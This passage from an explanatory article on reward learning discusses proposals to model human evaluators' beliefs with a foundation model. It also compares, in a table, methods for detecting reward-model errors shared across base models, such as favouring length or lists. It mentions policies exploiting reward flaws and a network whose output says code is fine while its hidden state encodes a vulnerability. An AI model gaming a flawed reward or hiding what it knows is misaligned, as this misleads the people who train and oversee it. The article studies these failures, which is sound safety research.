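Knowledge about R can substitute for missing ratings. In another of their examples, a child, Alice, rates stories based on rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of four suitable stories determine how much she values each feature. Three ratings are enough if the learner knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa.

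Nobody has a complete list of the features people care about, but Lang and Forré prove that a substitute works if it meets two conditions. It must be able to represent every combination of true values and ratings that the person's own features and beliefs allow, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. They propose building the substitute from a foundation model, a large pretrained network. The network's hidden state for an output would serve as λ. For ε, they suggest prompting the same network to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. A developer would fit a linear reward to people's ratings using ε, then apply the same weights to λ.

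The proposal is untested, and Lang and Forré call imitating human beliefs its most speculative part. A network prompted to overlook a vulnerability may output that the code is fine while its hidden state still encodes the vulnerability. The theory also uses numerical ratings, but comparisons determine ratings only up to a constant. With ordinary network features, that constant can lead to a wrong reward.

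### Errors that every base model shares

An ensemble of reward models with different pretraining seeds can reveal mistakes that only some of its members make. Whether the other methods can find a mistake common to all base models depends on its cause. The base models might all represent both length and accuracy but lead training to favour length when the comparisons don't separate the two. Or they might all lack a feature that people care about, in which case no weighted sum of their features gives the right reward.

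| Method | All base models favour the wrong one of two features | All base models lack the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble across pretraining seeds | Misses it | Misses it |
| Pessimism on fixed features | Detects the doubt, if the limit on the weights is loose enough | Misses it |
| Robust approach over every possible reward | Detects the doubt | Detects the doubt, if the states record the feature |
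| Alignment Auditor | Can miss it, because of its approximation | Misses it |
| Experts in several environments | Can correct it | Can correct it, if the states record the feature |
| Belief model built from a foundation model | Detects the doubt in principle | Misses it |

Pessimism does better than an ensemble in the first case because it depends on whether the comparisons vary in a given direction, not on whether the models disagree. The comparisons fail to separate length from accuracy however many base models favour length. Pessimism would have done little to prevent the bias towards lists in some optimised policies if lists varied independently of other qualities in the preference data, because the comparisons would then have covered that direction.

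The robust approach and the use of several experts can handle the second case because neither needs a base model. Both work with a complete list of states, which is practical for a grid but not for language. Of the methods in the table, only a belief model that correctly represents what the annotators overlooked corrects a mistake they make consistently. If every foundation model shares the annotators' blind spot, a belief model built from one will have it too.

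Detecting uncertainty in a reward model also doesn't show that the model is wrong. A network with thousands of features has many directions in feature space that the comparisons it was trained on barely cover, and most of them may be irrelevant to what people want. A policy that avoided all of these directions would hardly change from its starting point.
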